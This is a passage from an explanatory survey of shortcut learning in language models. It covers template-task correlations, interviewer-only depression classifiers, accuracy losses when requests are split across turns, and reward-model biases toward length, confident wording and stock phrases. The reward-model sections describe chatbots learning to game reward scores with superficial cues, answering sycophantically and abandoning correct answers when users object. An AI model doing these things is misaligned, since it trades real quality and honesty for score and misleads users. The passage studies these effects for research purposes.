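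Memorized facts are a simpler explanation for the answer about Paris. "Paris" and "France" occur together so often in ordinary text that a model might answer "France" to almost any sentence that mentions Paris and asks for nothing else. Shaib and colleagues point out that a model relying only on memorized pairs would do well on every kind of prompt, whether or not the template matched. The trained models did not, so memorization can't explain the fall from 0.94 to 0.40. But it could explain a single answer about Paris and some of the 24% of disfluent prompts that the model completed correctly with the wrong template. Training on invented places and countries would have helped separate the two explanations, because the models could not have learned those facts earlier.

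### Mixed results on released models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained on their artificial data. They took tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of tweets, from FlanV2, a collection that combines existing datasets with a fixed set of instruction templates. They replaced the words of each instruction to create synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrased versions, then compared instructions that seemed to belong to a task with ones that didn't.

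On the tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 for instructions in the first group and 0.48 for those in the second. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, but Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. With nonsense instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.50 on both groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored higher on the second group (0.44) than on the first (0.25). Some of these groups may have been very small. Llama's four scores on the first group were 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50, all multiples of one sixth, as they would be if that group had only six prompts.

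The way the researchers formed the groups is a bigger problem. They did not know exactly which combinations of text and template each model had seen in training, so they estimated this from the model's own answers. They counted a combination as "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with the exact wording of an instruction, and as "cross-domain" if it answered incorrectly. They then tested both groups with synonyms and the other variations.

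This method can produce a gap even if the model has learned no link between templates and tasks. Suppose a model misclassifies a tweet because one instruction is confusing. That combination goes into the "cross-domain" group. A synonym version of the instruction is likely to be confusing too, so the model will probably misclassify the tweet again. Combinations it got right will tend to stay right for the same reason. The gap between the groups would then reflect the model's existing difficulties with particular instructions.

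In another task, E-SNLI, models judged the relationship between two sentences. Llama-4-Maverick did about equally well on both groups, scoring 0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it had memorized pairs of entities, but this task has no pairs like Paris and France to recall. Llama could have memorized examples from the dataset, or read the two sentences and worked out what it was being asked to do.

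OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models the researchers could confirm was trained on the tweet and sentence-pair data, and they describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. The drops in accuracy show that the released models are sensitive to how an instruction is worded, but not that they learned this sensitivity from a correlation between templates and tasks. A better test for OLMo-2 would first sort the instructions by how often each template appeared with each task in its training data, then examine the model's answers.

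## Do models rely on who speaks and how the turns are arranged?

Software that screens for depression often works from the transcript of an interview. In several collections of interviews, a model given only the interviewer's questions can identify many of the depressed participants, even though the screening should depend mainly on what the participants say.

The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ) is the best known of these collections and contains interviews in American English with 189 people. An animated character called Ellie conducts the interviews, while a person in another room controls what it says by choosing from 191 fixed prompts. These range from "uh huh" to questions about sleep and therapy. Participants also filled in a short questionnaire about symptoms of depression, and their scores determine whether they are classed as depressed or as controls.

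Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained some models on only the participants' words and others on only Ellie's. They used a Longformer, which is a transformer for long texts, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links interviews through the words they contain and ignores word order. They measured performance with the **F1 score**. For one group, such as the depressed participants, this is

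F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of people the model correctly places in the group, *FP* the number it wrongly places there, and *FN* the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two groups. The evaluation set had 12 depressed participants and 23 controls, so the reported scores also reveal how many people each model classified correctly.

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
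|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 (26 of 35 correct) | 0.84 (30 of 35) |
| GCN | 0.85 (30 of 35) | 0.88 (31 of 35) |

Ellie's advantage is four interviews for the Longformer and one for the GCN, so these results don't establish that the questions are more informative than the answers, but they do suggest that the questions contain a strong signal. When Burdisso and colleagues counted a participant as depressed only if both GCNs agreed, macro-F1 rose to 0.90, the highest score anyone had reported on this corpus using text alone.

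The signal was concentrated in one part of the interview. The GCN assigns each word a probability of indicating depression, and the words it associated with depression clustered after the halfway point, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as one trained on all of them. One trained on only the first half scored 0.60.

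### Three collections of interviews

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with interviews in which Ellie runs automatically. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them diagnosed with depression by clinicians. Its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The table gives the Longformer's macro-F1.

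| Interviews | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, average of five splits | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, test set | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The ANDROIDS result is the most striking. With 116 people, a score of 0.98 means two or three errors, while 0.79 means about 24. The GCN's scores were closer together, at 0.97 for the interviewer's words and 0.93 for the participant's.

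On the DAIC-WOZ test set, which has only 47 interviews, the Longformer did worse with only the interviewer's words than with only the participant's. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that reads words in context may be less prone to this shortcut. That explanation is odd, because the model had only the interviewer's words to use. The researchers chose each model's settings by its score on the 35 development interviews, so the Longformer may have learned patterns that didn't recur in the test set. The GCN scored slightly higher with the interviewer's words on the same test set (0.62 against 0.59). On E-DAIC's test set, the participant-only Longformer did so badly that beating it is weak evidence that the interviewer's words offer a shortcut.

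The transcripts raise another doubt. ANDROIDS has no transcripts and E-DAIC has them only for the participants, so the researchers treated the audio between the participants' turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it with speech recognition software. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's text includes "Thanks for watching!", the kind of phrase such software sometimes produces from silence or noise. The interviewer's text might therefore also reflect how long participants paused or how the recording sounded, and a model could use that instead of the questions.

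Watawana and colleagues have some evidence that the questions mattered. On ANDROIDS, the GCN focused on questions about family, work and the past week. On the two English collections, it focused on how participants coped, whether they still went to therapy and whether they found it useful.

### Is the interviewer's question a spurious signal?

Ellie's questions depend partly on what the participant has already said. In an example from Burdisso and colleagues, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. The participant says yes, so Ellie asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. The GCN relied on four questions in this part of the interview, but not on the one about the diagnosis. This makes sense because Ellie can ask anyone about a diagnosis but asks the follow-up questions only if the answer is yes, so the follow-up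 questions indicate that the participant has been diagnosed.

A useful test is whether Ellie's question would still predict depression with a different interviewer. Eisenstein's invariance test is less helpful here because it doesn't distinguish the question from the participant's description of their symptoms. Deleting either one wouldn't change whether the participant is depressed, because the illness affects the participant's words and not the other way around.

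Suppose that half the participants are depressed, and that 80% of the depressed participants and 20% of the others report an earlier diagnosis. The interviewer asks about therapy only if the participant reports a diagnosis. A model that labels everyone who gets the therapy question as depressed is right 80% of the time. If a new script asks everyone about therapy, the model will label everyone as depressed, and its accuracy will fall to 50%. A model that uses the participant's answer about the diagnosis instead would still be right 80% of the time. Relying on the therapy question is therefore a shortcut, even though the question was informative under the old script.

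Even the participant's answer may be a poor guide for finding people whose depression nobody has noticed. A model that looks for signs of past treatment would do worst on those people. Its overall F1 score might not show this, but comparing the model's results for depressed participants with and without an earlier diagnosis would.

An interviewer-only model is a partial-input baseline, so its success doesn't show that a model given the whole transcript relies on the interviewer's questions. Burdisso and colleagues note that published models using both speakers' words have tended to score higher than those using only the participant's, which suggests that the models using both may rely on the questions. A more direct test would be to train a model on whole transcripts and then evaluate it on interviews with a different script.

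Leaving out the interviewer's words may not remove the signal completely. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) left out these words because of the earlier findings but kept 24 timing measures, such as the length of each speaker's turns and the delay before an answer. On the development set, timing alone predicted depression better than the participant's words or voice. Some of the timing measures describe Ellie's turns, so they could still reflect which questions Ellie asked. Timing and words combined scored 0.804 on the development set but only 0.669 on the test set, which had 45 usable interviews, 14 of them with depressed participants.

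### Changing what the user asks for

Early work on customer service dialogues found a similar weakness in how models read users' requests. A dialogue state tracker keeps a list of what the user wants, such as "food: British" and "time: 18:00", and updates it after every turn. In *CoCo*, Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) tested three trackers on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about topics such as restaurants, hotels and trains. A tracker got credit for a turn only if its whole list was correct.

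The researchers suspected that the usual test was too similar to the training data. For most of the names and places they checked, more than 95% of the values in the test set also occurred in training. Users also mentioned similar combinations of details in both sets. Those who gave the size of their party often gave a day or time as well, but seldom a type of food, so requests such as "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" were rare.

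To test less familiar requests, the researchers changed what the user wanted at a given turn and had a language model write a new message to match. The accuracy of one tracker, TRADE, fell from 49.4% to 18.6% when the new messages combined unfamiliar values with rare combinations of details. It could have scored 13.8% just from turns in which the user asked for nothing new. Paraphrasing the original messages lowered the trackers' accuracy by at most two percentage points, so a change of wording doesn't explain the fall. Human reviewers judged that 96% of the messages with rare combinations expressed the intended request correctly.

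The trackers did worse as the combinations became rarer, as would be expected if they had learned which details usually occur together. But much of the loss came from new names and other values alone, which may simply have been harder to recognize. Training on similar artificial dialogues raised the accuracy of TripPy, the best tracker, from 35.5% to 56.2% on the hardest set. CoCo changed only what the user asked for, so it didn't test the same request in a different arrangement of turns.

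### One request spread over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one math problem, the model must work out how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

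The researchers prepared 600 instructions for six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving math problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. They presented each instruction in three ways:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the pieces in one message, as a list.
- **Sharded:** the pieces spread over several turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

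The 15 models scored 39% lower on average with sharded instructions than with full ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on math. With concatenated instructions, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions accounts for little of the loss.

The researchers ran each conversation ten times and used the 90th percentile of the scores to measure the model's best performance. This fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often complete the task in one run but failed in another with the same instruction. A fixed rule, such as ignoring the middle turns, would probably have lowered the best scores as well. The outcome seems to depend partly on what the model happens to say during the conversation.

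Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations differ from real ones because the simulated user gives one piece of information at a time and doesn't behave unexpectedly. They believe real conversations would cause larger losses, but real users can also object to a wrong assumption. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

### Results on newer models

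Newer models still do worse when a request arrives in pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% with full instructions and 48.5% with instructions in pieces. (The paper gives the first average as 92.7%, which doesn't match its four task scores.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

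*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on all six kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 percentage points, followed by Grok 4.5 at 16.4. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, compared with about 28 in the original experiment. The newer models may be somewhat better at handling split requests, but the changed test conditions also made the losses smaller.

The loss is smaller in some other settings. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split multi-step factual questions into pieces and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Without access to documents, the models' answers scored 17% lower when the question came in pieces. The loss averaged 11.7% with a search system that used everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when the system used only the latest message, which might be no more than "that film".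 For some search systems, much of the loss appeared even when all the pieces came in one message, because the conversational wording made worse search queries. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy can therefore come from its search system instead of its language model.

Tests with real or changing requests also show losses, but these are harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. However, the follow-up questions may have been harder, and the test had no single-message version for comparison. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users changed their minds during the conversation, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% in relative terms. That task requires a model to discard old information as well as combine it with new.

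### Early assumptions or misunderstood users?

Laban and colleagues argue that models answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and rely too much on their own earlier answers. In the snowball problem, a model might answer three hours before the user mentions melting. When the user adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the correct answer becomes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 an hour. A model that relies too much on its first answer may not correct it.

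Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, since users dislike endless questions. They think the model goes wrong by misunderstanding what the user means. For example, a user who adds a detail without objecting to the previous answer may seem to have accepted it. They tested a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for a second model to answer. This raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5% to 72.6%, and the other two models improved by about 20 points.

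Either account could explain this improvement. The second model receives only the rewritten request, so the mediator also removes the earlier answers that Laban and colleagues blame. One of the mediator's rules was to ignore the AI's responses.

Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about what the user wants. That may be true of some real conversations, but not of this test. By the last turn, the user has supplied every piece of the request, and models do well when the same pieces come in one message. The mediator also recovered the request from the conversation, which it could not have done if the information had been missing.

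A better way to separate the explanations is to change the model's earlier replies but not the user's messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the replies with a placeholder in math problems split across turns, and accuracy partly recovered. In real conversations, a judge model flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 turns for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. In one example with another model, a user asked for a different data analysis method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

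Huang and colleagues tested the three most common kinds of error, which made up 96 of the 104 cases, by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge no longer found any of the errors, which suggests that the length of the conversation did not cause them. But some errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, and the replacement removed any earlier mistakes that the model could have carried over.

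Li and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. In 2,973 split conversations, they replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain is about 15% of the average gap in scores between full and sharded instructions, so the model's earlier replies don't seem to explain most of the loss.

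The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing every reply fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for calling software functions and fell by 13 for writing code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Since removing every reply discards useful work along with the mistakes, the average may understate the harm that bad replies do.

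To find the harmful replies, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations where splitting the request had lowered the score, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model continue from there. Of the 157 conversations whose final answer could only be right or wrong, 76 (48.4%) had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. But the models had several chances to succeed in each conversation, and their answers varied between runs even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. In a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than letting the model continue from the original one. Earlier replies can therefore cause failures, but some of the 76 conversations probably succeeded by chance.

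### What would make it shortcut learning?

These experiments provide good evidence that models are sensitive to how a request is divided into turns. To call this shortcut learning, researchers would also need to identify a rule that worked in training and show that it causes the failures. The rule might be "answer the latest message as if the request were complete" or "treat your own previous answer as correct". Either could have worked well if most training conversations began with a complete request and contained good replies.

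None of these studies examined how often that was true of the models' training data. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) attributes early guessing to training that rewards each reply without regard to the rest of the conversation. This is plausible, but the experiment tests a remedy rather than the cause.

Researchers trained five open models to wait or ask for missing information, and then to answer math problems split across several messages as they would answer the same problems in a single message. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the split problems rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, compared with its original score of 71.5% when all the pieces were in one message. Across the five models, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap between split and single-message accuracy. These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that better training can't help. They resemble BERT's recovery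 on HANS after training on similar examples, and suggest that the models already had the ability to solve the problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage of training, which mainly taught it to wait and ask, raised accuracy only to 55.6%, so answering too early was probably not the whole problem.

A direct test would train copies of one model on conversations that differ only in how often the first message contains the whole request. If early answering is a shortcut, the copies that saw complete first messages more often should guess more when information is missing and lose more accuracy when requests are split across turns. Their wrong answers should also match their guesses, such as "three hours" for Jay's snowballs. If all the copies lost the same amount of accuracy, the cause would more likely be a general difficulty combining information across turns.

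## Do reward models score the form of a reply instead of its quality?

Most chatbots are trained partly with a **reward model**, another model that scores their replies. The reward model learns from people's choices between two replies to the same message, and developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. If the reward model takes a shortcut and gives high scores for a superficial cue, the chatbot can learn to produce that cue. Experiments can test whether reward models rely on cues like the ones Ravuru and Srivastava found in preference data, such as length and stock phrases.

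### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models usually learn with the **Bradley–Terry model**, which turns the scores of two replies into the probability that people prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 73%. Training minimizes the average of −ln P for the replies people actually chose. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The loss is the same whether they chose a reply for its accuracy or its length.

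Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores the longer reply about 0.41 points higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training a chatbot on these scores can greatly magnify the difference. A common method rewards high scores but penalizes the chatbot for departing from its original behavior. Under this rule, the ideal chatbot gives a reply *y* with a probability proportional to

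π(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where π(*y*) is the reply's original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the longer one becomes about 58 times as likely as the shorter. A 60% preference among people has become a 98% preference in the chatbot. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

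### Rewriting replies without changing their ranking

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models depend on the form of a text. They started with RewardBench, a standard test in which the model should give the better of two replies the higher score. They rewrote its prompts and replies in 28 ways, such as adding typing errors, paraphrasing, translating into Spanish and back, or renaming the variables in a program. Some rewrites, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side, might make a reply look worse, but they should affect both replies equally and leave their ranking the same.

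All ten reward models lost accuracy, often falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Seven of them were classifiers that output a score directly. The classifier that was most accurate on the original test was no longer the most accurate of the seven under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

Most of these results show sensitivity to wording, and some of the rewrites are questionable. One puts the better reply before the prompt and tells the model to ignore that text. A reward model might reasonably mark down a reply that repeats it.

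Another rewrite comes closer to testing for a shortcut. In RewardBench's math problems, the final answer is always in a box in the better solution and under the heading "Answer" in the worse one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. If a model had ranked solutions by format alone, its accuracy would have fallen almost to zero, so format influenced some rankings but didn't decide most of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned this preference from a similar pattern in their training data.

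The researchers also trained a reward model to give each reply and its paraphrase similar scores. Across all the rewrites, its accuracy on ordinary chats fell by an average of 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for a model with standard training. On a harder set of chats, the drops were 8.7 and 16.6 points. However, this training also lowered accuracy on the original chats, from 93.6% to 90.5% on the ordinary set and from 70.6% to 66.4% on the harder one. On safety questions, the standard model remained more accurate even after the rewrites.

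This training hardly reduced the loss from paraphrases on the harder chats (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the loss from all other rewrites fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The training may have made the scores less sensitive to changes in general, instead of teaching the model to recognize paraphrases.

### When is length a spurious signal?

A longer reply can contain more useful information, so a reward model should sometimes score it higher. To test whether length itself affects the score, researchers need to change the length without making the reply more useful.

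Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length affects reward models' preferences, using grade-school math problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. If length doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

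None of the five reward models reliably chose the correct solution regardless of its length. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct one when that was much longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long replies, and seem to have overcorrected. Padding is a flaw, so the long solutions deserved a somewhat lower score, but a correct solution should still score higher than a wrong one.

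Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When the correct answer included this phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to prefer the confident one, although the hedged one was less misleading.

Some attempts to remove length bias compare scores across different prompts, which can mislead because some questions need longer answers than others. One published correction estimates the usual score for a reply of each length and subtracts it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this correction on the general instructions in AlpacaEval in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Across all prompts, it appeared to work, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037.

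But when a reward model selects the best of several replies, it compares replies to the same prompt. Among these, all four newer reward models now favored shorter replies, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their earlier preference for either long or short replies. The quality of the selected replies fell for two of the five reward models and rose for two. A different correction, proposed by Fein and colleagues, improved quality for four of the five, though some of the people who designed it also ran this test.

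### Correcting one bias can create another problem

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a chatbot which can no longer raise its score with longer replies may turn to some other feature that the reward model likes. To test this, they trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the leading reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

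They ran the training four times each without the penalty (λ = 0), with λ = 4 and with λ = 8. The table gives the averages.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence, trivia questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
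| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the replies, as intended, without changing multiple-choice accuracy. But at λ = 8, the chatbot got far more trivia questions wrong and expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalty discouraged hedging, and the reward model's preference for confident answers pushed the chatbot further toward confidence. This explanation fits the earlier finding about "I'm not entirely sure", but the results give it only limited support. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the trivia questions grew by 19 percentage points, 15 from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. A strong penalty might have made the chatbot worse at open questions without shifting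 it to a new shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence had become more influential. The runs also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy at λ = 8.

The penalty had no clear effect on agreement with the user, measured by how often the chatbot gave up a correct answer when challenged. Separate evidence links length to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the post. In a separate test where the models gave only a verdict, agreement had no reliable link with the length of their replies.

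A penalty on length might favor replies that side with the user, because disagreeing politely takes more words. The Reddit data show only that the two features occur together, and the training experiment found no clear sign that a length penalty increased agreement.

### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can guarantee that the correction will improve the chatbot, because whether it does also depends on how the features of the chatbot's own replies are related.

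Their proof uses a reward model whose score is the sum of three features, such as length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The correction removes length from the sum. Once training reaches its optimum, the average quality of the chatbot's replies differs from what it would have been without the correction by

−ρ/β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the chatbot's original replies. If longer replies tended to be better, with ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, the correction lowers quality by half a standard deviation. If longer replies tended to be worse, with ρ = −0.5, it raises quality by the same amount. The reward model and its benchmark score are identical in both cases. Rewarding length can therefore help one chatbot and harm another.

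Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a chatbot on the corrected scores, or using them to choose among its replies, and then measuring both quality and other biases. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to rule out a new bias. Twelve of them found that quality improved but didn't fully report what happened to other features, such as confidence and agreement.

### What remedies need to know in advance

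A length penalty works only if someone already suspects that length is a problem. Three methods from 2026 need less information.

- **BiasReducer** needs a list of possible biases, such as length, formatting, confidence and agreement. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, identify how each one appears in the reward model's activations, using a technique based on sparse autoencoders, and calculate a change to the model's final layer that reduces its effect. For a new dataset, the method chooses which changes to apply without knowing which replies people preferred.
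- **RewardExplainer** needs no list. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to suggest why one reply scored higher than another. They test each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one. They then retrain the reward model on pairs in which the worse reply has a feature they consider spurious.
- **CausalRM** needs neither a list nor a description of the bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the reward model's internal representation of a reply into two parts and calculate the score from only one of them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described in this section.)

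The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the better reply higher. For BiasReducer, the alternative is an earlier retraining method. For RewardExplainer, it is the same amount of ordinary preference data, and for CausalRM, it is an earlier training method called GoalRM. The BiasReducer figures are averages over five reward models, and the RewardExplainer figures are averages over three.

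| Remedy | Test set | Standard model | Alternative | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasReducer | RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| BiasReducer | Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| BiasReducer | JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| RewardExplainer | RewardHackBench | 72.5 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| RewardExplainer | JudgeBiasBench | 69.1 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| RewardExplainer | JudgeBench (general ability) | 64.3 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
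| CausalRM | Math, new datasets | 83.0 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| CausalRM | Dialogue, new datasets | 59.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 |

BiasReducer and RewardExplainer both have average scores of 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, but this doesn't show that they work equally well. The averages cover different reward models, and the two studies seem to have used the benchmark differently. Before any correction, RM-Mistral-7B scored 63.2% in one study and 69.0% in the other.

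BiasReducer's largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from cases where style conflicts with people's preferences. The original models scored well below chance on these cases, as expected if they favored style. The corrected models no longer favored the wrong reply on average, but their score of about 50% was still no better than chance.

The correction also affected chatbots trained on the scores. The average reply from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 to 331 words with the original version of RM-Mistral-7B, but to only 285 with the corrected version. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the replies trained with the corrected version slightly higher for quality (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). Replies from Llama-3.2-3B became less sycophantic, with almost no change in quality. These tests cover length and sycophancy, but not stated confidence or accuracy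 on factual questions, so they could miss the kind of harm Lamparth and colleagues found.

RewardExplainer can find biases that nobody has listed, but someone still has to decide which of them are spurious. From 50 pairs of replies scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious features, including padding, formal wording, repeating details from the user's message and adding a precise statement of uncertainty. Their example of the last, "with roughly 80–90% confidence", has no basis in the user's question, so it shouldn't raise the score. But honest statements of uncertainty are useful, and training a reward model against them could make overconfidence worse.

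The explanations are also often wrong. At best, 48% passed both tests: adding the feature raised the score, and removing it lowered the score. Much of RewardExplainer's improvement on RewardHackBench may come from more training, since ordinary preference data produced 3.7 of the 5.7 points. The evidence is better on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data produced only 1.4 of the 4.7 points.

### Can a reward model find the spurious part by itself?

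Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM with a planted cue. In the training data, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each kind. When trained and tested with the cue, a standard reward model scored 59.2% and CausalRM scored 70.6%. When trained and tested without it, the standard model scored 70.6% and CausalRM scored 72.3%.

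This is good evidence that the standard model learned a shortcut, because the researchers controlled the correlation and then removed it. If they added the phrase to each test reply independently, 42% of the pairs would have it on only one reply. A model that always chose the reply with the phrase in those pairs would be about 62% accurate overall, so the standard model seems to have relied heavily on the phrase. The test measures reliance on stock wording. Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't agree with anything the user believes.

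It is less clear why CausalRM resists the cue. The method trains a second predictor to predict people's preferences from the part of the representation that the score doesn't use, and trains the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. This strips the unused part of any information that predicts preferences, including spurious signals, so it could push those signals into the part that determines the score. CausalRM also limits how much information that part can hold, which may keep the cue out, but the limit applies to core features as well as spurious signals.

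In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) work out what a method would need to reliably distinguish a reply's quality from its form. One option is to measure the suspected bias, such as length, and keep only information that is statistically independent of it. This could also discard useful information, since detailed replies tend to be longer.

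The other option is to compare different people's choices. A method can recover the core features if everyone uses all of them and no spurious feature influences everyone. This also requires some further assumptions, including that each person's score is a weighted sum of hidden features. If everyone who supplies the training data prefers longer replies, it's impossible to tell from their choices alone whether they are biased or length is part of what makes a reply good.

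## How can a shortcut be traced inside a model?

Deleting "please" from a message can show that a model's answer depends on the word, but not which parts of the model respond to it or how they affect the answer. Researchers with access to the model's activations can investigate both. If they identify the parts involved, they may be able to switch them off and see whether the errors stop, without retraining the model.

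### Scoring the words of the input

**Input attribution** gives each token a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. A high score for "please" could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to test. But different methods of computing the scores often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one of BERT's predictions about a film review. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer could not tell from these results whether the model was judging the film by the people in it.

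The four methods measure different things:

- **Gradient:** how much the output would change if the numbers that represent the token changed slightly.
- **Gradient times input:** the same quantity, multiplied by the token's own numbers.
- **Integrated gradients:** the average gradient along a gradual path from a blank input to the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two.
- **LIME:** the weight of each token in a simple linear model, fitted to the outputs when random sets of tokens are missing.

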